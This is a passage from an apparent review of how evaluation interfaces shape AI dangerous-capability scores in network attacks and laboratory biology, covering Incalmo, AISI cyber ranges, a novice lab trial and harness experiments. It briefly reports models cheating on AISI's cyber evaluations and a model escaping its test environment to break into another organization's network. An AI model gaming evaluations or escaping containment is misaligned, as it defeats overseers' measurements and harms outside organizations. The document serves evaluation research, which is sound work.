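The five high-level steps are general; scanning a network, for example, is useful in almost any attack. Singer and colleagues designed the underlying programs to work on any network layout, and most of the benchmark is a reasonably good test of this. They designed ten of the 40 networks by hand, based on public accounts of real attacks and on earlier research. A program generated the other 30 by choosing the number of machines, their connections and the targets at random. It then created a route to each target and gave each stage of the route a known weakness or a common configuration mistake.

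A bigger concern is that the same team chose the weaknesses and built the library of ways to exploit them. Writing about an earlier version, Anthropic acknowledged that the team had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that attackers would have to add new ones to threaten real networks. The 37 successes therefore show how the system does when its library covers the flaws in a network. They are much weaker evidence of how it would do against a real company, whose flaws might not be in the library. A checking program also made sure that every target in MHBench was reachable, which real attackers can't count on.

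That earlier version also came out in 2025, and its figures are easy to confuse with the newer ones. It reports tests of six models on ten networks. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, the only success was Claude 3.5 Sonnet copying one file from one network.

### Sonnet 4.5 with standard tools

The shell results soon went out of date. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (January 2026) describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some of the same networks. The model had only a command line and standard open-source security tools.

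On the Equifax network, three Claude models had the following results without the layer:

| Model | Result on the Equifax network |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Failed all five trials |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Took a single file |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Took all the personal data in two of five trials |

The Sonnet 4 row comes from Singer and colleagues, who may have used a different prompt from Anthropic's. Even so, the improvement is large for models released within little more than a year of each other.

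Sonnet 4.5 made no progress without Incalmo on five of the nine networks in the follow-up. The Equifax network may have been unusually easy for the model because the breach is one of the best documented in history. According to Anthropic, the model instantly recognized the weakness that the real attackers had used and wrote working code for it without looking anything up. The model might have needed more time to exploit a less famous weakness.

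### Cyber ranges in 2026

A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attack and defense. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has built two. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do it. "Cooling Tower" focuses on industrial control systems. AISI's reports on the two ranges don't mention a translation layer like Incalmo.

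In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The figures for May are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

| Tested | Model | Completed "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Never (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts (22 steps on average) |
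| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. In April, the earlier version got stuck in the office part of that network and did not reach the industrial equipment.

These scores could be too low, because performance was still rising when the models reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. They could also be too high, because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators should ideally check how a model achieved each success.

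Results were weaker on another set of ranges. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight company-like networks with 156 machines, 113 of them decoys that led nowhere. The models got a standard collection of security tools and short instructions for using them. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%, excluding 12 trials in which it refused to attack.

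Telling the models the network's layout helped several of them only a little. Also telling them where the specific weaknesses were raised GPT-5.5's score to 46.3%. The models wasted many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. Even after taking over a useful machine, they often didn't search it properly for logins and other information. In the Incalmo experiments, searching for information was also the only kind of step at which copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed little promise.

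Liu and colleagues also tried PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for this kind of work, on some cases that every other agent had failed, and it failed them too, for much the same reasons. A specialized harness therefore doesn't always produce an improvement like Incalmo's. This may be because PentestGPT-V2 organizes a language model's work, while Incalmo took over most of the execution.

The consulting firm Booz Allen deliberately gives models as little help as possible in its tests. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), each of 18 models typed commands on an attacker's machine, with no menu of tools and no extra software. Only Claude Mythos took full control of the test network both with a stolen login and without one. By late October, the firm had tested 30 models and placed three at the highest level, according to its *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026). The new leader, Claude Opus 5, took full control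 in every attempt.

For weaker models, a good interface still seems to make a large difference. Booz Allen reports that a Claude Sonnet model rivaled Mythos once it had an "attack harness" with tools, memory and help recovering from failures. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th of 18 with a score of 13, compared with 80 for Mythos. Booz Allen gives no score for the version with the harness, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Part of the improvement might not be due to ability. The firm notes that a model may refuse an attack in one setup and carry it out in another, and a refusal scores the same as a failure.

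### The assisted score as an early warning

Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of 40 network attack tests with the translation layer. With the shell, it succeeded on 3 of the same 40, and in those 3 it took less than a quarter of the targets. The 37 successes therefore did not show that Sonnet 4 could attack company networks by itself in 2025.

The assisted score also reflected the models' own ability to plan, which was already good enough to get them through a network when something else handled the execution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed Incalmo to make progress on the Equifax network, but a model released a little over a year later sometimes completed the whole attack without it. A few months after Anthropic reported this, other models were completing AISI's 32-step range. An evaluator who looked only at the shell results from 2025 would have had little reason to expect such rapid progress.

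The assisted score was a useful warning about later models largely because Incalmo supplied skills that models were already acquiring. Developers also train models to write correct commands and keep track of long tasks for ordinary programming. If Incalmo had instead given the model secret information about its targets, there would have been much less reason to expect later models to succeed without it.

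The assisted score was still an imprecise forecast. It didn't indicate when models would match it without help, or which models would. Sonnet 4.5's lack of progress on five of nine networks shows that unaided ability arrived unevenly. Small models succeeded with Incalmo in 2025, while Sonnet 5, a much newer model, got no further than initial access without help in Booz Allen's test, though on a different and possibly harder network. This is also only one case, judged in hindsight. Other assisted scores may have been forgotten because later models never matched them alone.

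The assisted score described what some attackers could already do. Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code so that defenders could use it, but attackers can use it too. An attacker who added tools for the weaknesses in a particular network wouldn't have to wait for a better model, which is one reason for evaluators to report scores with and without the translation layer.

### Networks without defenders

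All the Incalmo tests took place on networks that nobody was defending. This simplification affects the assisted and unassisted scores alike, because it is part of the environment and not the interface. A model in MHBench can scan dozens of machines or guess passwords without consequence, whereas in a real company either could set off an alarm, and someone might cut off the attacker's access.

The same is true of AISI's ranges, which have no active defenders or defensive software and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It does conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. In May, AISI said it was adding active defenses to its evaluations, but in July it still described its ranges as lacking them.

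Tests on undefended networks are still relevant to real companies, because many companies have defenses that they don't use in practice. Equifax had rules for detecting stolen data as it left the network, but according to Singer and colleagues, nobody was actively monitoring them.

Some of the ranges in *AgentCyberRange* do have some defenses, including antivirus software, fake services meant to detect intruders, and a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The models coped well with the antivirus software and often found another way when it deleted their files. They were much worse at staying hidden. They repeatedly set off the fake services and left warnings in the logs, which could have exposed them in a real company. The eight ranges differ in too many other respects to show how much the defenses lowered the scores.

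Booz Allen describes its test network as "live, defended". The network had intrusion sensors, and the firm used their records to check what each model had done. The firm doesn't say whether anyone responded to the alerts during an attack, so "defended" may mean little more than "monitored". *CyScenarioBench*, a private benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, has environments with monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, but Irregular's description of the benchmark gives no scores.

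Booz Allen also makes the largest claim about active defense. In its own tests, coordinated countermeasures such as feeding false information to the attacking model cut attackers' success by more than 95%. The Next Web notes that nobody has independently verified this figure and that the firm launched a product for disrupting such attacks at the same time. If the figure is even roughly right, scores from undefended ranges greatly overstate what models could do against a company that prepares for them, though probably few companies have done so yet. Booz Allen also cites a July 2026 incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into the production network of another organization, which presumably had at least ordinary defenses.

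## Biology evaluations in which people or automated laboratories do the physical work

A language model can carry out a whole network attack by typing commands, but laboratory biology requires physical work. A person or an automated laboratory has to do that work, and so serves as the model's action interface. Most tests of biological risk score only answers, designs or plans, on the assumption that someone could carry them out.

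OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the safety documentation for a life-science research model, lists eight tests of biological and chemical risk. In all of them, the model answers questions or makes predictions, for example by troubleshooting a laboratory protocol in writing. Tests that use real experiments often begin after the physical work is done. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, for example, introduced a benchmark in which models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks.

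Physical tests are rare more because of the time they take than because of their cost. The largest one took a team of four more than a year, while companies usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and planning its release. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of that trial at $1.9 million, which is between its figures for two leading written tests ($0.4 million and $2.9 million).

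### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

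The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to choose the method and materials themselves.

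The language-model group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. For the last two weeks, they could also use GPT-5. The researchers arranged for the safety classifiers that block dangerous questions to be switched off. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Almost nobody did, and the models made no detectable difference:

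| Completed the three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The trial had only nine successes in total, so the uncertainty is large. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is therefore strong evidence that novices with mid-2025 models did not succeed 27% or 40% of the time under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that the models were useless.

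Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

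### The Los Alamos pilot

*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had results more favorable to the models but only ten participants. Employees with no laboratory experience had three days to make bacteria produce a protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people succeeded with the model and one without it. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without the model, chance alone would produce a split at least this favorable to the model about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, one more person had succeeded in the model group than in the internet-only group.

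The pilot's most informative result may be a failure during preparation. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound, hoping it would guide beginners better, but it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The final setup, which used o1, had fewer such problems.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The models in the larger trial had done very well on written tests. According to METR, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

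Novices also benefit much more from models when the work is entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of written or computational tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with models were about four times as accurate. Scale Labs, one of the organizations behind the study, reports that novices with models outperformed trained experts on several of the tests. But the best model working alone often beat the novices with models. So people lost some of the models' ability just by passing questions and answers back and forth, even though the tasks involved no physical work.

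A common explanation for the disappointing laboratory results is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing or watching. Some evidence from the trial supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

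However, growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and novices did better at it than the researchers had expected. Models also seemed to help most with this task. The language-model group did slightly worse than the other group at assembling DNA, which begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and the right method for joining them, a problem that a person can solve entirely on a computer.

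Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see where people had gone wrong on this task:

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the language-model group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
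| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Of the 60 who requested materials, 31 chose the wrong pieces or method, and only 17 chose correctly and then failed at the lab work.

Among those who chose correctly, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose the right materials may also be more careful in the physical work. Even so, better advice alone might have raised the success rate considerably.

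This reanalysis makes the tacit-knowledge explanation less convincing, but it doesn't show that written tests predict how well models help people in the lab. The models often gave wrong advice on a problem that required no physical skill, even though they had outscored most virologists on a written test. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions and include the relevant details, whereas beginners often don't know which details matter. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed badly when prompts were poorly written.

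Novices also give a model poor information about the experiment. In the language-model group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, so their models had only what they typed about the cells or equipment. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### Newer models and more experienced hands

The trial's results are already out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poor prompts better, and they expect that a new trial could show a larger benefit. Scores on written tests have also continued to rise. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61%, excluding questions it refused to answer, on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%. The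 5.2% completion rate is therefore a poor estimate of what novices could do with today's models, but we can't work out from written scores how much higher the new rate would be. Better advice would help most with choosing materials, and perhaps less with the bench work at which 17 people failed.

The person doing the lab work can also make a large difference. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had proposed changes to a standard, harmless method for joining pieces of DNA, and that the changes produced a 79-fold improvement when people tested them in the lab. OpenAI did this work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). The novices had the same model for the last two weeks of their trial but showed no comparable gain. The two results don't measure the effect of skill, because improving one reaction is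 very different from getting a beginner through a long series of tasks. But they fit the idea that a model is more useful to someone who can already do the work and recognize a bad suggestion.

METR also points out that the trial measured the model's ability together with the participants' ability to use it. People who had practiced for months, or had better software around the model, might get more out of the same model.

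### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's automated laboratory

Robots can do all the physical work instead of a novice. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The project aimed to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply, using a mixture of chemicals and cell components instead of living cells.

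Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, reports that the laboratory tested more than 36,000 different mixtures over six months, or about 200 a day, and returned roughly 150,000 measurements. It also reports that the cost of the protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698.

GPT-5 chose what to mix and learned from the results, while Ginkgo's robotic stations did the physical work. This division of labor resembles that between a model and a robot arm with ready-made skills. Technicians still worked among the machines.

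The lower cost is good evidence that the whole system worked, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. To work that out, we would need to know how many of the model's designs the software or staff rejected or corrected before the robots ran them. It would also help to know how much an ordinary optimization program would have lowered the cost with the same 36,000 tries. Such a comparison would be realistic, because automated laboratories existed before language-model agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of A-Lab, which made inorganic materials using robots and machine-learning software that chose informative experiments. The survey concludes that language models add flexibility and planning to such laboratories but still depend on the underlying engineering.

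Laboratory software can do more than pass on commands. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) presents AutoDNA, a system for making, copying and sequencing DNA and related molecules. Its software manages the instruments and adapts procedures to the instruments' current state. The paper criticizes earlier automated platforms for being unable to monitor how an experiment is going. A model connected to one of those platforms could send sensible commands and receive no sign of a problem until the results came back.

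People may also have to repair the laboratory robots. The title of a June report by Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests how this can work. If such repairs are frequent, the people who make them are part of the interface, and reporting a success rate without counting the repairs overstates the system's autonomy.

### Simulated laboratories and the choice of experiments

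OpenAI has begun to include automated laboratories in its risk tests, though only in simulation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test by Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan several weeks of genetic work on harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance after the start. The simulated facility was advanced and well-resourced. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result.

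This test covers much more of the work than a set of questions does, but its results depend on how faithfully the simulation reproduces the ways real experiments fail. The results also apply mainly to people with access to such a facility.

Even with perfect robots, a model would still have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records from 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the researchers had to choose their next step. The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. The scores may be low partly because the grading followed what the laboratories had actually decided, so a reasonable alternative could lose points. Still,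 the results suggest that automating the physical work would not fix some of the models' important weaknesses.

### Which interface a dangerous user would have

Written tests overstated what beginners could do with the models of mid-2025. A model that outscored most virologists did not make novices competent in the laboratory within eight weeks. This was true even though participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which someone working in secret would first have to obtain, and never had to combine the tasks into one project.

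Evaluators can't assume that the novices' results apply to everyone. Trained biologists have better lab skills and ask better questions, and METR notes that the trial addressed only the threat from novices. Studies of expert teams would be harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for new research.

Automated laboratories could reduce the need for skilled manual work, and frameworks such as Anthropic's MHS are making it easier to connect models to them, but it is less clear how soon this will matter for misuse. A highly automated laboratory may be able to do only a narrow range of physical tasks, and a company that rents one out can inspect what its customers order. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a lot but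 that it helps them less in the laboratory.

For a lone beginner, a trial in which people do the lab work is the more realistic test, provided that the models are current. For a group with trained staff or its own automated laboratory, the novices' 5.2% could be far too low, and a high score on a written test is a more serious warning. METR proposes running physical trials about twice a year to check how well the faster written tests predict what people can do.

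## Experiments that isolate the interface's share of a score

Suppose one agent solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks and another solves 50%. The ten-point gap could come from the model, the harness, the parser that turns the model's text into actions, or an environment that changed between the two tests. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the data, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them. To find the cause, researchers have to change one component while keeping the others fixed.

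The parser alone can change a score substantially. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven existing benchmarks into one shared harness. On a set of database tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, although the tools and the scoring rule worked as before. Judging by the logs, this was largely because the original parser had expected actions in a text format that the model often got wrong. The original score therefore partly measured the model's ability to follow that format, as well as its skill with databases.

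### When the ranking depends on the interface

Here are invented success rates for two models and two interfaces:

| | Basic commands | Ready-made skills | Gain from skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Model B | 55% | 70% | 15 points |

Model B scores higher than Model A with basic commands but lower with skills. The skills raise A's score by 25 points more than they raise B's. This difference is an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of the interface depends on the model. Without an interaction, both models would gain the same number of points and the ranking could not reverse.

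An interaction also means that the interface's share of a score difference depends on whether we change the interface or the model first. Model A with skills scores 25 points higher than Model B with basic commands. If we change the interface first, the skills add 15 points to B's score, and replacing B with A adds another 10. If we change the model first, the score drops by 15 points, and the skills then add 40.

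With more models and interfaces, researchers usually split each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + interface effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The interaction is the part of a score that the averages don't predict. In the table, the overall average is 61.25%. Model A averages 1.25 points less, and scores with skills average 13.75 points more, so the predicted score for A with skills is 73.75%. The actual score is 80%, so the interaction is 6.25 points.

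Model rankings can reverse when the harness changes. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 45 bug-fixing tasks, four times each, in different harnesses. In the Codex harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 36% and MiniMax M3 solved 31%. In OpenCode, DeepSeek solved 32% and MiniMax solved 63%.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared a common harness with the harness associated with each model family. DeepSeek's model gained 4.4 points in its own harness, while GLM lost 6.8 in its own. The average of these changes is close to zero, which would wrongly suggest that the choice of harness hardly matters.

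Estimates of how much harnesses matter overall differ widely:

- Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores.
- Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model.
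- *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found the opposite across many benchmarks, with a spread between models 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because each depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. The study with the ratio of 7.8 deliberately used three models of similar ability and three harnesses ranging from minimal to elaborate. It also counted six ranking reversals out of a possible nine, but three of the six depend on a half-point lead, or one attempt out of 200.

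None of the three isolates the action interface, since a harness also manages memory, retries and much else. That requires a narrower change.

### PIPE: the same commands under new names

Developers often train agents on records of a stronger model's successful runs. The trained model may learn what each command does, or it may only learn which words to type, and both would produce the same score on the interface used in training. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PIPE to tell the two apart.

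PIPE renames an environment's commands but keeps the tasks, the description of each command and the way the environment responds. In one version, the new names are synonyms, such as "press" for "click". In the other, they are meaningless symbols, so the model has to read the descriptions. The researchers did this for 16 environments. These are the scores, out of 100, on one version of WebShop, a simulated online store:

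| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The three AgentLM models had been trained on recorded runs from the same collection of environments, and each lost more than 90% of its score with either set of new names. AgentLM-14b scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with the original names and 52 points lower with synonyms.

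This table compares different models, so something other than the training could explain the contrast. A second experiment rules that out by testing the same four open models before and after training. These are the results for one of them, Qwen3-8B, averaged over both kinds of new names:

| Environment | Original names, before → after training | New names, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
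| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 46 → 51 | 50 → 37 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 60 → 86 | 53 → 63 |
| WebShop (a different version) | 11 → 86 | 14 → 83 |

In ALFWorld, training raised the model's score on the familiar interface but lowered it on the same tasks when the commands were renamed. Less than half of the gain in SciWorld carried over to the renamed commands, while nearly all of the gain in WebShop did. So this kind of training can lead a model to learn real skills, memorize commands or do some of both, and the score on the familiar interface doesn't show which.

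A drop after renaming is evidence of memorization mainly because models without this training usually did about as well with the new names. If renaming had made the tasks harder, their scores should have dropped too. In the logs from one household task, where "go to" had become "navigate to", the trained agent kept typing "go to" even after the environment's response gave the new command. In SciWorld with synonyms, Gemma3-4B used old command names about 13 times per task after training, compared with 0.15 times before.

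Gu and colleagues also offered models the old and new names side by side, as equally valid commands, and measured which they preferred:

interface reliance = exp(average over tasks of log[(old + 1) / (new + 1)])

Here "old" and "new" are the numbers of calls made under the old and new names in a task. A result of 1 means no preference. In one version of ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 scored 0.96 and the smaller of two AgentLM models scored 15.5.

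But in the version of WebShop where the AgentLM models had collapsed, their reliance was close to 1. They could apparently use the new names as long as the old ones were also available, so a preference for familiar names can't fully explain the collapse. GPT-5 mini's drop to 1.3 with symbols also needs another explanation, unless its developers had trained it on something similar.

The effect was generally weaker in environments with only a few commands, where memorizing names saves a model little effort.

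Training on varied interfaces may reduce agents' dependence on a particular interface. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) penalized models for choosing different actions when equivalent commands had different names. This made agents more robust to interface changes they hadn't trained on. However, their system replaces every command name with a neutral label before the model sees it, so part of the robustness to new names comes from the relabeling rather than the training.

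### ANI-Gamut: levels of network control

PIPE changes the names of commands but not how much each command does. Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, changed the level itself, for agents that configure computer networks. They used one model throughout, with the same prompt, information about the network and limits on steps and text. Their scheme has seven levels, but they have tested only four:

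| Level | What the agent can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Type any command on a device | Measured |
| A1 | Type configuration commands only, and restore a saved state | Measured |
| A1+ | The same, with certain destructive commands blocked | Measured |
| A2 | Edit each device's settings in a standard structured format | Concept only |
| A3-T | Request a whole service, which software sets up, checks and undoes if it fails | Measured |
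| A3-R | Edit a master record that software keeps the network in line with | Concept only |
| A4 | Combine A3-T and A3-R | Future work |

The main test involved five changes to the live network of a customer with 25 sites. The agent failed all six attempts at A0 and succeeded in all six at A3-T, with the same six starting conditions at both levels. If the level made no difference, the chance of six differences all in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. This is fairly strong evidence that A3-T is better for this task, but it is of little use for estimating the size of the advantage elsewhere.

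On a simpler task, setting up a new service, the agent succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts at A0, 7 at A1 and 11 at A1+. Even the difference between 4 and 11 could be due to chance (p = 0.09). When the researchers disrupted the network during this task, the agent succeeded in 0 of 4 attempts at A0, 2 of 4 at A1, 1 of 4 at A1+ and 4 of 4 at A3-T.

The agent never damaged another customer's service at any level. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this partly to the network, which keeps customers separate, so the result doesn't show that typing raw commands is safe in general.

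The pilot also can't show why A3-T did better, because four things changed together: the agent's requests had a fixed structure, the software could undo failed changes, engineers had worked out the procedure in advance, and the requests traveled by a route that the disruptions didn't affect. The researchers have designed an experiment that separately varies the limits on commands and the ability to restore a saved state, but the pilot includes no results from it. They also predict that higher levels help weaker models more. Testing for this interaction effect requires more than one model.

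### Agents that ignore the assigned interface

All of this assumes that an agent uses the interface it was given, but *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero et al., 2026) found that agents often don't. The study was designed to compare a command line with MCP, the standard for offering functions to a model. Agents had to make a small change to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub and submit it for review.

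In an early experiment, agents had access to GitHub's MCP tools in 21 runs. They used only those tools in six runs, only typed commands in another six, and both in six more. In the remaining three, they called no tools. Telling the agents to use the assigned tools made little difference.

Removing access to the other interface worked better. In the main experiment, agents assigned to MCP had no login for reaching GitHub from the command line, and agents assigned to the command line had no MCP tools. All 25 command-line runs with usable records used only the command line. Of the 17 MCP runs, 11 used only MCP tools, and two still never called one.

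A comparison of interfaces can be distorted when some runs don't use the interface they are counted under. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents succeed 90% of the time with typed commands and 60% with MCP tools. If two thirds of the runs counted as MCP actually use typed commands, the MCP group will score 80%, and the measured gap will be 10 points instead of 30.

Leaving out the runs that broke the rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because agents may switch interfaces mainly when a task gets difficult, and the remaining runs would then be the easy ones. Blocking the other route and also checking the logs is better. This applies to the desktop experiments too, where a "screen" agent can often open a terminal.

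Researchers can also find faults in the experiment itself by reading the logs. In one of Alier Forment and colleagues' runs, GitHub rejected every MCP call because of a mistake in a settings file. The run looked like an ordinary partial failure, and only the agent's closing message mentioned the cause. Before they found the mistake, more than 40% of the spending on MCP runs seemed to have gone to failures. After they fixed it and repeated the run, the figure was 12.9%.

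The planned comparison of MCP and command-line runs was inconclusive. Across 13 matched pairs, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as much input text as the command-line run, with a median ratio of 0.93. In each group, 3 of 19 runs failed.

### Choices in designing a comparison

Equal step limits favor higher-level interfaces because each command does more. In the ANI-Gamut test with five changes, the agent needed 3 steps at A3-T. At A0, it used all 40 allowed steps and completed about 85% of the required connections. It might have finished with more steps, so the six failures could partly reflect slowness rather than inability.

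An equal token budget would not necessarily favor A0, though, because an attempt at A0 used about 375,000 tokens, enough for nearly nine attempts at A3-T. Reporting success at several budgets would avoid choosing a single limit and show whether the agent's success rate at the lower level ever reaches its rate at the higher one.

The effort spent on each interface is harder to equalize. Bracciale and colleagues used the same agent at every level without tuning it for any level, but A3-T includes procedures that engineers had written and tested beforehand. They argue that network operators wouldn't put years of work into an agent that types raw commands. That argument is reasonable for an operator choosing a product, but the result then compares the interfaces together with the engineering behind them. A fairer test of the interfaces would give engineers the same number of hours to work on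 each one, using practice tasks that don't appear in the test.

Using one standard harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. When Zhu and colleagues moved simulated customer-service tasks to their shared harness, DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell by 35.5 points.

Repeated runs are necessary because scores can change even when the settings don't. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one model's score on 15 tasks changed from 73% to 87% when it was rerun with identical settings. The largest difference the paper found between harnesses for any one model was 27 points, only about twice that 14-point change. Researchers also need to say how they combine the runs. In Zhang and colleagues' bug-fixing tests, MiniMax M3 in OpenCode solved 82% of the tasks at least once in four runs, but an average of 63% per run.

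A designer must also decide whether to remove help with perception and help with control separately. ANI-Gamut keeps the agent's information fixed and changes only its commands. Bracciale and colleagues cite an experiment that kept the commands fixed and added tools for inspecting a mobile network, which raised an agent's success rate at repairing the network from 11% to 61%.

Testing how much exact object positions and high-level functions each help a model, and whether they interact, takes four settings: neither, each one alone, and both together. CaP-Bench's single-program tiers remove exact positions first and high-level functions second, so they leave out the setting with exact positions and only primitives. Without it, nobody can tell whether exact positions help much more when a model has to work out every grasp itself.

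## How dangerous-capability evaluations should count assistance from the interface

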